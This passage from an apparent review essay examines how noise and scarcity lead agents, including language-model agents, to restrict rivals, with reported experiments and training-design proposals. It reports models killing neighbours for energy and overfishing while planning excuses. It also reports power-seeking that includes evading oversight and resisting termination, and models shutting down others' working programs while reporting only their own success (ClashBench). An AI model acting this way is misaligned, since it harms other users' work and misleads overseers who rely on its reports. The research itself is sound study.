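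Suppose two agents normally share the day's apples equally. One of them can guard a grove, which keeps the other out but takes effort worth 3 apples. The guarding agent still gets half of the apples that grow elsewhere and can use at most 10 apples a day.

| Apples per day | Where they grow | Average gain from keeping the rival out | Gain minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Always in the guarded grove | 2 | −1 |
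| 10 | Always in the guarded grove | 5 | 2 |
| 20 | Always in the guarded grove | 0 | −3 |
| 10 | In one of four groves at random | 1.25 | −1.75 |

With 10 apples a day, guarding a grove is worthwhile if the apples always grow there, but not if they could grow in any of four groves. The chance that they grow in the guarded grove must be above 60%. Guarding is also not worthwhile when food is very scarce, because there is too little to gain, or very abundant, because there is enough for both agents. Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality among Human Foragers*, describes the same lower and upper thresholds for food in studies of animals. She also cites evidence that pied wagtails defend territories when food is dense and predictable, and feed in flocks when it is patchy and short-lived.

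The prediction can be reconciled with the earlier refuge calculation, in which more wind gave an agent more reason to keep a rival out of the only sheltered place. The refuge is always calm and never moves, so it is easy to defend, and the wind elsewhere makes it more valuable. Noise should therefore discourage exclusion when it makes the contested resource unreliable, but encourage exclusion when it makes a reliable resource harder to replace.

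The theory also applies less well to a beam than to a fence. If the agent in the example could spend the same effort to remove its rival for the whole day, it would gain 5 apples wherever they grew, for a net gain of 2 apples in both the predictable and unpredictable worlds.

Evidence from people is mixed. Cashdan reports that Dyson-Hudson and Smith applied the theory in 1978 to the Basin-Plateau Indians, the northern Ojibwa and the Karimojong, and found that they were territorial only where resources were dense and predictable. But among the four Kalahari Bushman groups she studied, the most territorial lived where resources were sparsest and least predictable. She attributes this to the way these groups exclude outsiders. They control who may join them instead of patrolling a boundary, so excluding outsiders takes little more effort when the territory is large.

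*An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* (2014) tested the theory against a rival model using a large ethnographic database. The results fit the rival model, which predicts less ownership where resources on land are dense and predictable. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on how people are able to exclude others.

An experiment by Perolat and colleagues gives some support to the part of the theory about how hard a resource is to defend. It compared maps that had the same apples in the same places but different walls. Rewards were more unequal when each region had a single entrance than when it had several or there were no walls. Where exclusion was easy, the first agent to learn it could take most of the apples for a long time. This comparison varied how hard the apples were to defend but not how predictable they were.

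### Randomised layouts in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams of agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek and varied the randomness of the layout. Hiders earn a point at each step when all of them are out of sight and lose one otherwise, while seekers earn the opposite. The seekers can't move during the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents can move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

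The hiders first learned to run away and the seekers to chase them. The hiders then learned to build forts out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them. The seekers then used the locked ramps to climb onto boxes, which they rode to the fort, and the hiders learned to lock every spare box before building. By the last of these six stages, the hiders were constraining the seekers by keeping them out of the fort and taking away their tools.

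Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less randomness between games:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
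| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps agents discover how to use tools, but their results don't clearly show that agents learn more elaborate exclusion in more random worlds. The number of stages fell only when they removed the walls, which made the layout less random but also took away surfaces that hiders could build against. Fixing the number and shapes of the boxes made no difference. Fixing the starting positions left the number of stages at two, though the hiders apparently built forts instead of carrying boxes as shields.

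Results from a simpler arena also suggest that the walls mattered more than the randomness. The arena's inner walls were fixed and only the doors changed position, yet the hiders still learned to block the doors with boxes and pull the ramp inside. Within each game, the random layouts changed only when players moved something, so they gave agents more varied practice without making the world noisy during play.

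Another version comes closer to testing economic defendability. Hiders could also earn points by eating food while hidden. Food appeared one piece at a time, and after a hider ate it, another piece appeared at a random spot in a central square. When the square was one-sixth as wide as the arena, the hiders learned to build a fort around all of it in about 15 billion samples of experience. When it was one-fifth as wide, this took about 45 billion. When it was one-quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort around themselves.

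This is what the theory predicts if food that could appear in more places is less worth enclosing. However, the largest square's perimeter is also 50% longer than the smallest's, and the hiders had only eight boxes for either. If the food moved around the largest square on a fixed route, experimenters could tell whether the food's unpredictability or the length of the fence discouraged the hiders.

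In a final version, the hiders lost points whenever the seekers ate. Fifty pieces of food were spread over a square two-thirds as wide as the arena, and Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of it as possible. Instead, while the seekers couldn't move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and boxed them in. The two teams had exactly opposite rewards, so the hiders' motive for confining the seekers did not depend on noise. But the result shows a limit to the ecological prediction, because agents that can't easily enclose a resource may confine their rivals instead.

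## Language-model agents under noise, risk and survival pressure

The reinforcement learners in the previous sections learned their behaviour in the environments where researchers studied them. A language model is already trained when an experiment begins. Researchers describe a situation in a prompt, the model replies with a move, and its weights (the numerical parameters set in training) do not change in response to the outcome. Nearly all the experiments below therefore vary the situation presented to a trained model rather than the environment in which it was trained.

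If a model attacks its neighbour when a prompt describes a shortage, it learned that response in earlier training, possibly from what people have written about shortages or about the game itself. This doesn't tell us whether training in an environment with shortages or noise would make the model more likely to attack in a calm one. Some of the agents below keep a memory of earlier rounds and can adjust to them, which is a limited form of learning, but they lose the adjustment once the memory is gone.

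Further training can change a model's conduct without any change to the prompt. In *Social Priors* (2026), five agents share a fishery, and the researchers replaced one member of a stable group with a model trained further to be antisocial. In the first month of one run, it caught 30 tons while the others caught 10 each, and it planned its excuses beforehand. One such agent was enough to break the group's cooperation. Overfishing takes away the others' option to fish, so the training affected how much one agent limited the rest. But the researchers trained the model's social attitudes directly, so the study does not show which attitudes would develop in a noisy world.

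### Flipped moves and the spread of aggressive strategies

The most direct test of noise used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer models, to write strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds. In each round, a player earned 3 points if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers told the models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, collected 25 strategies of each kind for each model and prompt style, and converted them into programs. In the noisy matches, each player's move had a 10% chance of being switched to its opposite, which is the kind of environmental noise that Mahadew and Shock added to their game.

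There were three styles of prompt. The default prompt described the game. In the "refine" version, the model also criticised its strategy and rewrote it. The "prose" version first disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, but the models still tended to recognise the game's structure and use strategies from game theory.

The strategies then competed in a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. Each of twelve players had one of the three attitudes. Every player played every other, drawing a strategy at random from those written for its attitude. The program then copied one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaced a player chosen at random. This repeated until all twelve had the same attitude.

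If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population. A population that started with four aggressive players would end up aggressive 33% of the time, and one that started with eight would do so 67% of the time. The table gives results for ten of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and starting population.

| Model and prompt | Aggressive players at the start | Ended aggressive without noise | Ended aggressive with noise |
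|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 4 of 12 | 14% | 16% |
| ChatGPT-4o, default | 8 of 12 | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 4 of 12 | 19% | 28% |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine | 8 of 12 | 49% | 63% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 4 of 12 | 13% | 23% |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose | 8 of 12 | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 4 of 12 | 4% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 8 of 12 | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 4 of 12 | 16% | 37% |
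| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine | 8 of 12 | 50% | 60% |

Noise raised the share of populations that ended aggressive in nine of these ten cases, and the average share rose from 30% to 40%. With 100 populations per case, each difference has a standard error of four to seven points, so chance could explain several of the smaller changes, including the one decrease. Chance is much less likely to explain the largest increases, of 25 and 21 points.

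Starting numbers alone would produce an average of 50%, so noise mostly weakened the selection against aggression, without clearly favouring aggression in any case. With Claude's default strategies, noise reduced what two cooperative players earned from each other from 2.99 points per round to 2.07, while an aggressive player facing a cooperative one earned about 1.4 either way, so aggression became less of a handicap. With ChatGPT-4o's prose strategies, noise raised what aggressive players earned against cooperative ones from 2.29 points to 2.53. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can mask aggression. Without noise, a player that breaks a long run of cooperation must have meant to, but with noise it may have been an accident, so the case for retaliating is weaker.

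The one decrease also has a plausible explanation. Without noise, ChatGPT-4o's default aggressive strategies earned 1.81 points against each other, while cooperative strategies earned only 1.55 against them, which protected an aggressive majority. With noise, aggressive strategies earned 1.52 against each other and cooperative ones earned 1.69 against them, so the majority lost that protection.

These results describe selection among strategies, not the models' own inclinations. The models wrote aggressive strategies because the researchers asked for them, so the neutral strategies are a better guide to what a model does without that request. Under the default prompt, ChatGPT-4o's neutral strategies earned 2.99 points per round against each other without noise and 2.55 with it, and Claude's earned 2.98 and 2.31. Two players that always tried to cooperate would earn 2.89 with one move in ten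 flipped, so the neutral strategies must have defected on purpose too, probably in retaliation for accidental defections. Noise therefore reduced cooperation, but the partner could still choose either move in every round. The selection procedure removed some players from the population, but no player could choose to eliminate another.

Selection can also spread selfish strategies when no noise masks them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study with newer models, simulated 512 users who copied the combinations of model and attitude that earned more. The games had deterministic payoffs, yet in larger groups selfish strategies came to dominate and collective welfare was low.

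### The risk of a shared catastrophe

Risk can make an agent restrict others only if the agent responds to risk. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models respond to risk, using 3,950 games. Six players start with 40 units each. The game lasts ten rounds, and in every round a player can give nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common pool. Everyone keeps what they have left if the group's contributions add up to at least 120. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

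An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone contributes that much, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. To maximize its average payoff, a group should therefore contribute nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units when p is above one half.

The researchers first had six copies of one model play each other at 11 levels of risk, from 0 to 1. Four of the models (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) contributed about 20 units each at every positive level. Their average contributions at risks above and below one half differed by at most 0.2 units. Grok 4.20 usually contributed much more than its share and kept contributing after the pool was full. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with people under the same rules, groups reached the target in half the games when the risk was 0.9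 and in none when it was 0.1.

Equal contributions at 10% and 90% risk do not rule out risk aversion, because very strong risk aversion could produce them. A player that values its savings at their square root values the certain 20 units at 4.47 and an uncertain 40 at 6.32 × (1 − p), so it prefers the certain sum once the risk p exceeds about 0.29. With logarithmic utility, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the player prefers the certain sum at any positive risk.

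It can't explain contributions when p is 0, because there is nothing to protect. Four of the five models contributed anyway, with averages from 18 to 37 units. Huynh and colleagues conclude that most of the models defaulted to an equal split, though they mean this only as a description of behaviour, not of how the models reason. When asked separately which of two plans paid more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they contributed almost the same amount.

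GPT-5.6 Luna was the exception, contributing nothing when there was no risk and about 20 units otherwise. When the prompt added that only its own final payoff mattered, it contributed an average of 0.2 units at zero risk, 7.7 at 10% and 20.1 at 90%. The same sentence led Claude and Gemini to contribute almost nothing at zero risk, but they still contributed about 20 units at 10%. A model's response to risk can depend on whether the prompt states a goal.

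This experiment varied the probability of loss, p, and therefore also uncertainty, which is greatest when p is one half. Contributions that stay flat across the whole range are evidence against models responding readily to either the size of the danger or its unpredictability. In separate games with scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions by the four models other than Grok, while risk explained at most 5%. The players could not exclude or restrain each other, so a model that ignored risk when contributing might still respond to it if it could restrict a partner, though these results give no reason to expect that.

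### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests agents in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents that compete for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can gather energy, give some away, send messages, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt describes these rules without telling the agent to survive.

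In the harshest trials, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and none on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83% of trials.

An attack here clearly constrains the victim, but the researchers created scarcity, not noise. The environment never supplied any energy, and each action used a known amount. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and one that immediately killed its neighbour could last about twice as long. This longer survival is enough to explain an attack even if the neighbour's behaviour is perfectly predictable.

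The neighbour may still have mattered as a source of uncertainty. In one trial, an agent said it was considering an attack partly because its neighbour had not answered a message. Another agent fought back after its neighbour attacked it. These are single examples, and a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice. A cleaner test would keep energy the same in all trials and have the neighbour always announce its next move truthfully in some trials and stay silent in others.

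The study also had no matched trial with plenty of energy. In larger simulations where energy did appear on the grid, GPT-4o often shared it but occasionally attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked too. These simulations had many more agents, so comparing them with the two-agent trials doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity.

With an added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to 0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. If so, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as a survival instinct that the models acquired from human writing. The sensitivity to framing could also arise if the models were continuing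 the kind of story they had been given.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) had sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gather food on a small grid and give up a fixed amount of it each turn. Pasichnyk increased the pressure in steps by raising that amount from 2 to 7 while keeping the food supply the same. Agents used tokens for trade and could also spend one to injure another agent on the same square.

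Attacks fell as the pressure rose, from 76 and 85 in two runs at the lowest level to 19 at the highest. Much of this fall was because agents died sooner and had less time to fight. As a share of all actions, attacks fell only from roughly 12% to 9%. Most levels had a single run, so this small decline may be chance, but there is no sign that greater scarcity made these agents more aggressive. They also attacked often at the lowest level of pressure, whereas neither of the two Claude models in Masumori and Ikegami's trials attacked even with no food. The models and the rules both differed, so either could explain this difference.

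### Fewer jobs, sabotage and the threat of termination

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small language models answered exam questions as jobs. They gained energy for correct answers and lost energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, with larger models losing more. A model that ran out of energy became inactive until another donated some to it. Each model was prompted to maximise its own energy in a competitive version and the group's energy in a cooperative version.

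To create scarcity, the researchers reduced the number of jobs per round from twelve to six. The three smallest models still lasted all 30 rounds of the competitive version. Models chose the same job about 17 times per run instead of 13, and split the reward if more than one succeeded. This made them poorer, but with half as many jobs, they would collide more often even if none chose jobs to obstruct the others.

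In a separate condition with twelve jobs, a model could spend 10 units of energy to make one job worthless to everyone. This limits other agents because it removes a way to earn energy. Across all runs, the models did this only four times, and each time it was Qwen3-8B in the competitive version.

The low count of sabotage is reassuring about gratuitous harm, but it is a weak test of the inclination to restrict others. A saboteur gained nothing by destroying a job, because its goal was to have a lot of energy rather than more than its rivals, and the rivals still had eleven other jobs. Hansen and colleagues did not combine sabotage with scarcity, but even with six jobs, destroying one would leave the saboteur with fewer opportunities too. An action that reserved a job for one agent would be a better test, because the agent could then gain by shutting others out. Varying the number of jobs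 at random around the same average could test the effect of noise.

The models were sometimes self-serving in subtler ways. Before each round they recommended actions to one another, and in the competitive version they more often steered several rivals towards the same job while choosing a different one themselves. The recommendations were not binding, so the rivals could still choose any action.

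An explicit threat of termination made little difference to power-seeking in *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026). Seven models worked as computer administrators, and in some runs the prompt warned that they would be terminated if they failed too many tests. An automated judge looked for power-seeking, meaning attempts to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the task needed. It flagged about 2% of tasks without the threat and 1% with it. When the prompt mentioned that reviewers would look for shortcuts, the rate was about 2% with or without the threat. Differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers varied the threat, not the predictability of the environment, and each model worked with no other agent to constrain.

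### Random losses from shared trees

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing random shocks to resources in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*. They placed groups of GPT-4 agents and groups of people in a version of Harvest, a game in which apples grow back faster when more remain. A bot that overharvested was always present. One, two or three times per episode, each apple on any tree with more than one apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of disappearing.

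The researchers scored how well each group preserved the apples and trees, shared the harvest and recovered from the shocks. As the shocks became more severe, people's scores stayed high, but the scores of GPT-4 agents that couldn't communicate fell sharply. Agents that could send messages did better than those that couldn't at every level of disruption, though their scores also dropped sharply when the shocks were both frequent and severe.

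More severe shocks removed more apples but were not necessarily less predictable. If ten apples each have a 30% chance of removal, three are lost on average. At 70%, seven are lost on average, but the standard deviation is 1.4 apples in both cases, so the conditions differ mainly in scarcity. Adding more shocks also removes more apples while adding randomness. The groups met the conditions in a fixed order, from mild to severe, and the GPT-4 agents carried memories forward, so experience rose along with severity.

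The players could attack, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. The harvest was slightly less equal when players could communicate, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that players may have been keeping the bot away from the apples. If so, the bot's overharvesting gave them a reason unrelated to the shocks. To test whether unpredictability makes players more inclined to constrain others, researchers could count attacks on the bot and on other players separately, with and without shocks, while keeping the average number of apples removed the same.

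### Votes to expel a member

Some newer studies let language models punish each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents in a public goods game choose between an institution that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents choose whom to punish and also vote on a shared norm, in both harsh and rich environments. Punishments that only take resources, like the fines discussed earlier, don't restrict their target.

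Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, measured exclusion directly. Five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each needs seven units of fish per round and starves if it falls short once its savings run out. The agents can propose laws as short computer programs, including laws that expel a member. A sandbox runs each proposal on a copy of the game and shows the voters its effects. A majority can then enact it.

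Rehm varied how many fish the lake could support. In the abundant version, the agents could take 50 units per round indefinitely, more than the 35 they needed. In the other two, the lake's capacity declined until it could sustain 32.5 or 28 units. The declines followed a set course, so he varied scarcity without adding noise.

In the live games, the agents often proposed expulsion but seldom agreed to it. Laws whose preview named someone to expel made up 17% of proposals, and 1.6% of them passed, compared with 35% of laws that limited catches. Rehm also took one expulsion law from a game and asked eight models to vote on edited versions of it. Support rose from 8% of votes when the law would expel a named agent at once to 55% when it would expel an agent in some later round, so that the preview showed no victim.

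Delay affected the vote more than anonymity did. In a follow-up, a law that would expel one unnamed agent immediately won 15% of votes. Most voters understood what the delayed law would do, since two-thirds described the removal in their own words when they saw the usual one-line summary.

Scarcity made the models more willing to accept expulsion. The middle column below shows how often they accepted a law expelling them when the prompt contained no extra advice. The last column compares the delayed expulsion law with an otherwise identical law that raised the selected agent's catch limit.

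| Catch the lake can sustain at the end | Votes for own expulsion | Support for delayed expulsion, relative to the harmless law |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 4% | 22.6 points lower |
| 32.5 units | 8% | 5.2 points lower |
| 28 units | 34% | 2.8 points higher |

In the scarcest lake, the voters no longer disfavoured laws that expelled someone. Expulsion constrains its target, so this is good evidence that scarcity can make language models more willing to restrict another agent. The voters had a practical reason to accept expulsion, because four agents need only 28 units per round, exactly what the scarcest lake could sustain.

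When Rehm gave the group a shared reserve of 100 units of food at the start of the scarcest game, the agents almost stopped proposing expulsion and redistributed the reserve instead. The share of games that lasted all twelve rounds without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and nobody left the group in ten of the eleven successful games. Letting the models reason longer produced the same survival rate, but every successful game involved expelling members.

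Prompt wording could matter as much as scarcity. In the scarcest lake, agents voted for their own expulsion 91% of the time when the prompt mentioned a duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when it told them to act in their own interest. Averaged over all three lakes, the self-interest instruction also raised support for expelling another agent by 13 points. A comparison between calm and noisy worlds would therefore need to use the same instructions in both and repeat the test with several wordings. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses a similar design for the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the payoffs fixed while varying how the prompt presents the agent's persona, the rules and the record of past rounds, with 30 simulations per condition.

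Experimenters could use Rehm's fishery to test environmental noise by varying the lake's capacity at random, but they would need to correct the average supply. The fish left after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Suppose the lake holds 100 units of fish and the agents take 50. With a fixed capacity of 100, the stock returns to 100. If the capacity is instead 80 or 120 with equal probability, the stock returns to 80 in a bad round and 100 in a good one, for an average of 90. Unless the experimenters restocked the lake, the noisy version would also have fewer fish, and any extra votes for expulsion could be due to scarcity rather than unpredictability.

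## Designing training environments that do not reward restriction

Developers have begun adding noise to training environments on purpose. Language-model agents usually train with clear instructions and reliable tools, then have to deal with vague users and failing services. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, describes this as a fundamental mismatch and recommends adding noise to training. Roboticists use a similar technique called domain randomisation. As *AgentRobustBench* (2026) explains, they vary conditions such as friction and sensor noise in simulation, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the robot has trained on. The Chinese company Meituan trained a language model with several kinds of noise of increasing complexity, according to *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026).

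### Training with ambiguous users and faulty tools

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) developed a training method called NoisyAgent. The agent uses tools to complete tasks for a user played by another language model. A noise generator makes some users' messages ambiguous, inconsistent or long-winded. It also alters some tool results by replacing them with errors, cutting them short, or adding false or irrelevant information. The underlying task stays the same and remains solvable.

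The agent makes 64 attempts at each task. Training starts without noise. Whenever the success rate on noisy attempts comes within five percentage points of the rate on clean ones, the program makes the noise harder and adds it to more attempts, up to half of them. So that noisy attempts aren't marked down for being harder, the program scores clean and noisy attempts separately, subtracting each group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If half the clean attempts succeed and a quarter of the noisy ones do, a clean success scores 1 and a noisy success scores 1.73.

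The table compares NoisyAgent with the same learning algorithm without noise, for two sizes of Qwen3. The figures are percentages of tasks completed, averaged over four runs.

| Model and type of task | Noisy test, ordinary training | Noisy test, NoisyAgent | Clean test, ordinary training | Clean test, NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, retail | 31.8 | 36.4 | 46.5 | 47.6 |
| 8B, delivery | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
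| 32B, airline | 39.0 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| 32B, delivery | 23.8 | 28.8 | 27.3 | 29.0 |

Mixing clean and noisy attempts was essential. When Chen and colleagues put noise in every training attempt, the 8B model completed only 13.3% of the noisy delivery tasks, fewer than when it was trained without noise.

NoisyAgent also made fewer tool calls in noisy retail tasks (11.4 per task instead of 13.7) and wrote about twice as much. But the study did not measure how agents behaved towards other agents. Each agent served one simulated user, so we can't tell from the results whether noisy training makes an agent more likely to block or stop anyone else.

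### Where the noise comes from

NoisyAgent adds less environmental noise than its name suggests. Its altered tool results are observation noise, because they change what the agent reads, and its inconsistent users are a source of social unpredictability. Restricting another agent does not fix a faulty tool, so developers who want an agent to cope with tool faults can add faults that no other agent causes, without giving it a reason to restrain anyone.

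*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) randomly makes half the simulated drivers in each episode "probing" agents, which receive extra reward for increasing the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours. This exposes the other drivers to situations they handle badly. But because probing drivers make driving harder for the others, the training might also reward an ordinary driver for boxing one in, if it could do so without losing much reward.

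Developers can't always replace erratic neighbours in training with a safer kind of noise. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that robustness to one kind of noise, whether in observations, actions or the environment, did not carry over to the other two. Robustness to noise that affects every agent also did not carry over to noise that affects only one. An agent that has to work among erratic neighbours therefore probably needs to train with some.

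Noise in training is sometimes unnecessary. In January 2025, MIT News reported on a Pac-Man experiment in which noise made the ghosts jump to random squares. When agents trained with and without noise had explored mostly the same areas, those trained without noise played better. A developer should check that adding agents that behave unpredictably improves performance before including them.

### Whether restricting others is possible and cheap

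Training can't reward an agent for restricting others if the agent has no way to do so. But such an agent also doesn't learn to leave others alone when it could restrict them, and its users may later give it more power.

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do with such power. It gave 17 models tasks that needed a resource already in use, such as a graphics card or a meeting room, along with the privileges to stop whatever was using it. In 44.5% of runs, the model completed its own task and made the existing task fail. In one run, GPT-5.5 shut down a working program to free memory, then reported only that its own job was running. Asking models to avoid affecting existing work lowered the rate only to 38.2%.

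The conflicts in these tests came from limited or exclusive resources, so models will restrict others even without noise. The rate was 13.9% when the tasks competed for something divisible, such as processing speed, and 54.5% when one task held a lock or reservation. Xie and colleagues recommend quotas, isolation and narrower privileges. A training environment could include these measures and also give the agent ways to wait, share or ask.

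If restriction remains possible, the penalty for it should exceed the agent's gain. For example, the assistant could win its user an extra 0.2 goals per episode by preventing one blocked move. If it can't tell when the bystander will get in the way, it has to freeze the bystander 17 times to cover all 50 steps, so a penalty of just over 0.01 goals per freeze removes the motive to restrict. If it can foresee the blocked move, one freeze is enough, and the penalty has to exceed 0.2. So when each freeze is penalised, an agent can have more incentive to restrict a predictable bystander than an erratic one.

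### Whether the objective allows for others' variability

Yang and colleagues suggested that their empowerment-maximising assistant froze the bystander less often because its objective already treated the bystander as random. A related choice is whether the objective assumes the agent can react to disturbances as they happen.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) illustrates this with a grid in which a safe corridor leads to an open square. In the square, a wrong move can trap the agent for a long time, and which moves are safe depends on its exact position. Under the classical definition of empowerment, the agent commits to a sequence of moves in advance. Noise soon makes any such sequence dangerous, so the agent prefers to stay in the corridor. An agent that chose each move based on its current position learned to cross the square safely.

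Calculating empowerment as if the agent can look before it chooses can also remove a motive to freeze a neighbour. Suppose a neighbour in a hall with two doors reverses half the agent's moves at random, but the agent can see each time what the neighbour is about to do. If the calculation treats the agent's door as chosen beforehand, its empowerment is 0 bits, and freezing the neighbour raises it to 1. If the agent can look first, it can choose the opposite door when necessary, so it already has 1 bit and gains nothing by freezing the neighbour. This works only if the agent sees the disturbance in time to respond.

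Designers can also make agents uncertain in ways that reward paying attention to each other, as Baker did with uncertain social preferences.

### Making others' lost options count

Penalizing an agent for freezing others doesn't stop it from blocking a hallway instead. A more general approach is to include other agents in the objective. Researchers have tried rewards based on other agents' future returns, their available choices, and mutual influence.

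Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, in *Be Considerate*, reward an agent for

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the expected future return of others,

where α₁ and α₂ set how much it cares about itself and about them. In one experiment, two agents each need the same key to enter a factory, make a box and leave. The second agent follows a fixed rule, while the first learns. With α₁ = 1, the results depend on α₂:

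| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight just above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to make the first agent return it. If the weight is above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points so that the second can gain 8.

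Caring about one agent can still lead to restricting another. In a second example, one agent loses 20 points whenever anyone crosses its garden. The learning agent weights that loss ten times as heavily as its own reward, so it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route.

The method also requires an estimate of what every other agent values, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain a realistic one. The learning agent may sometimes avoid finishing its task, because the penalty for harming others comes only at the end. Because the reward depends on other agents' returns rather than their options, the learning agent isn't penalised for freezing a neighbour that was going to stand still anyway.

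In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) train a helper agent without needing to know what other agents value. The helper earns more reward when another agent, the leader, has more choices. The paper measures choice as the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps, the entropy of the leader's future state, or the entropy of its next action.

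When the helper looked far enough ahead, it held open a door the leader needed. In a foraging game where two agents had to pick apples together, the helper did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than with helpers that shared its reward.

The helper was rewarded only for the choices available to the leader, but it still constrained the leader. When it looked only one step ahead but valued later steps highly, it blocked a dead-end corridor that contained the leader's apple, because a dead end offers few choices.

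Measuring choice by entropy causes a further problem in noisy worlds. Suppose a leader in the hall always chooses the left door. In still air its future state is certain, so the entropy is 0 bits. If a draught reverses half its moves, the entropy rises to 1 bit, although the leader now has no control over where it goes. A helper rewarded for higher entropy could therefore gain by leaving the leader in the draught. Empowerment avoids this error, but Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that estimating another agent's empowerment requires knowing its possible actions and having a simulator of the world.

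The third approach rewards agents for being able to influence each other. Van der Heiden and colleagues define transfer empowerment as the most information that one agent's action can carry about another's next action. An agent that ignores its partner, or can't respond to it, scores 0. In a task where three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding, adding this reward to MADDPG, a standard multi-agent learning method, raised the success rate from 80.5% to 89.9%. Rewarding the group's joint empowerment raised the success rate to 95.9% and cut collisions from 53.3% to 13.3%.

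Transfer empowerment requires a separate calculation for each ordered pair of agents, so three agents need 6 calculations and thirty need 870. Van der Heiden and colleagues tested it only with agents that all shared one reward. Agents with separate goals could learn to control each other, because although freezing a partner would lower the transfer empowerment reward, the reward would be highest when the partner obeyed every command.

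### How a penalty for change can cause interference

Another way to protect others is to penalise an agent for changing the world. The danger is that it may then prevent changes that others want to make, as in the sushi restaurant of Krakovna and colleagues, where some penalties led an agent to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry human could eat it. The agent's reward there was

task reward − β × difference from a baseline state,

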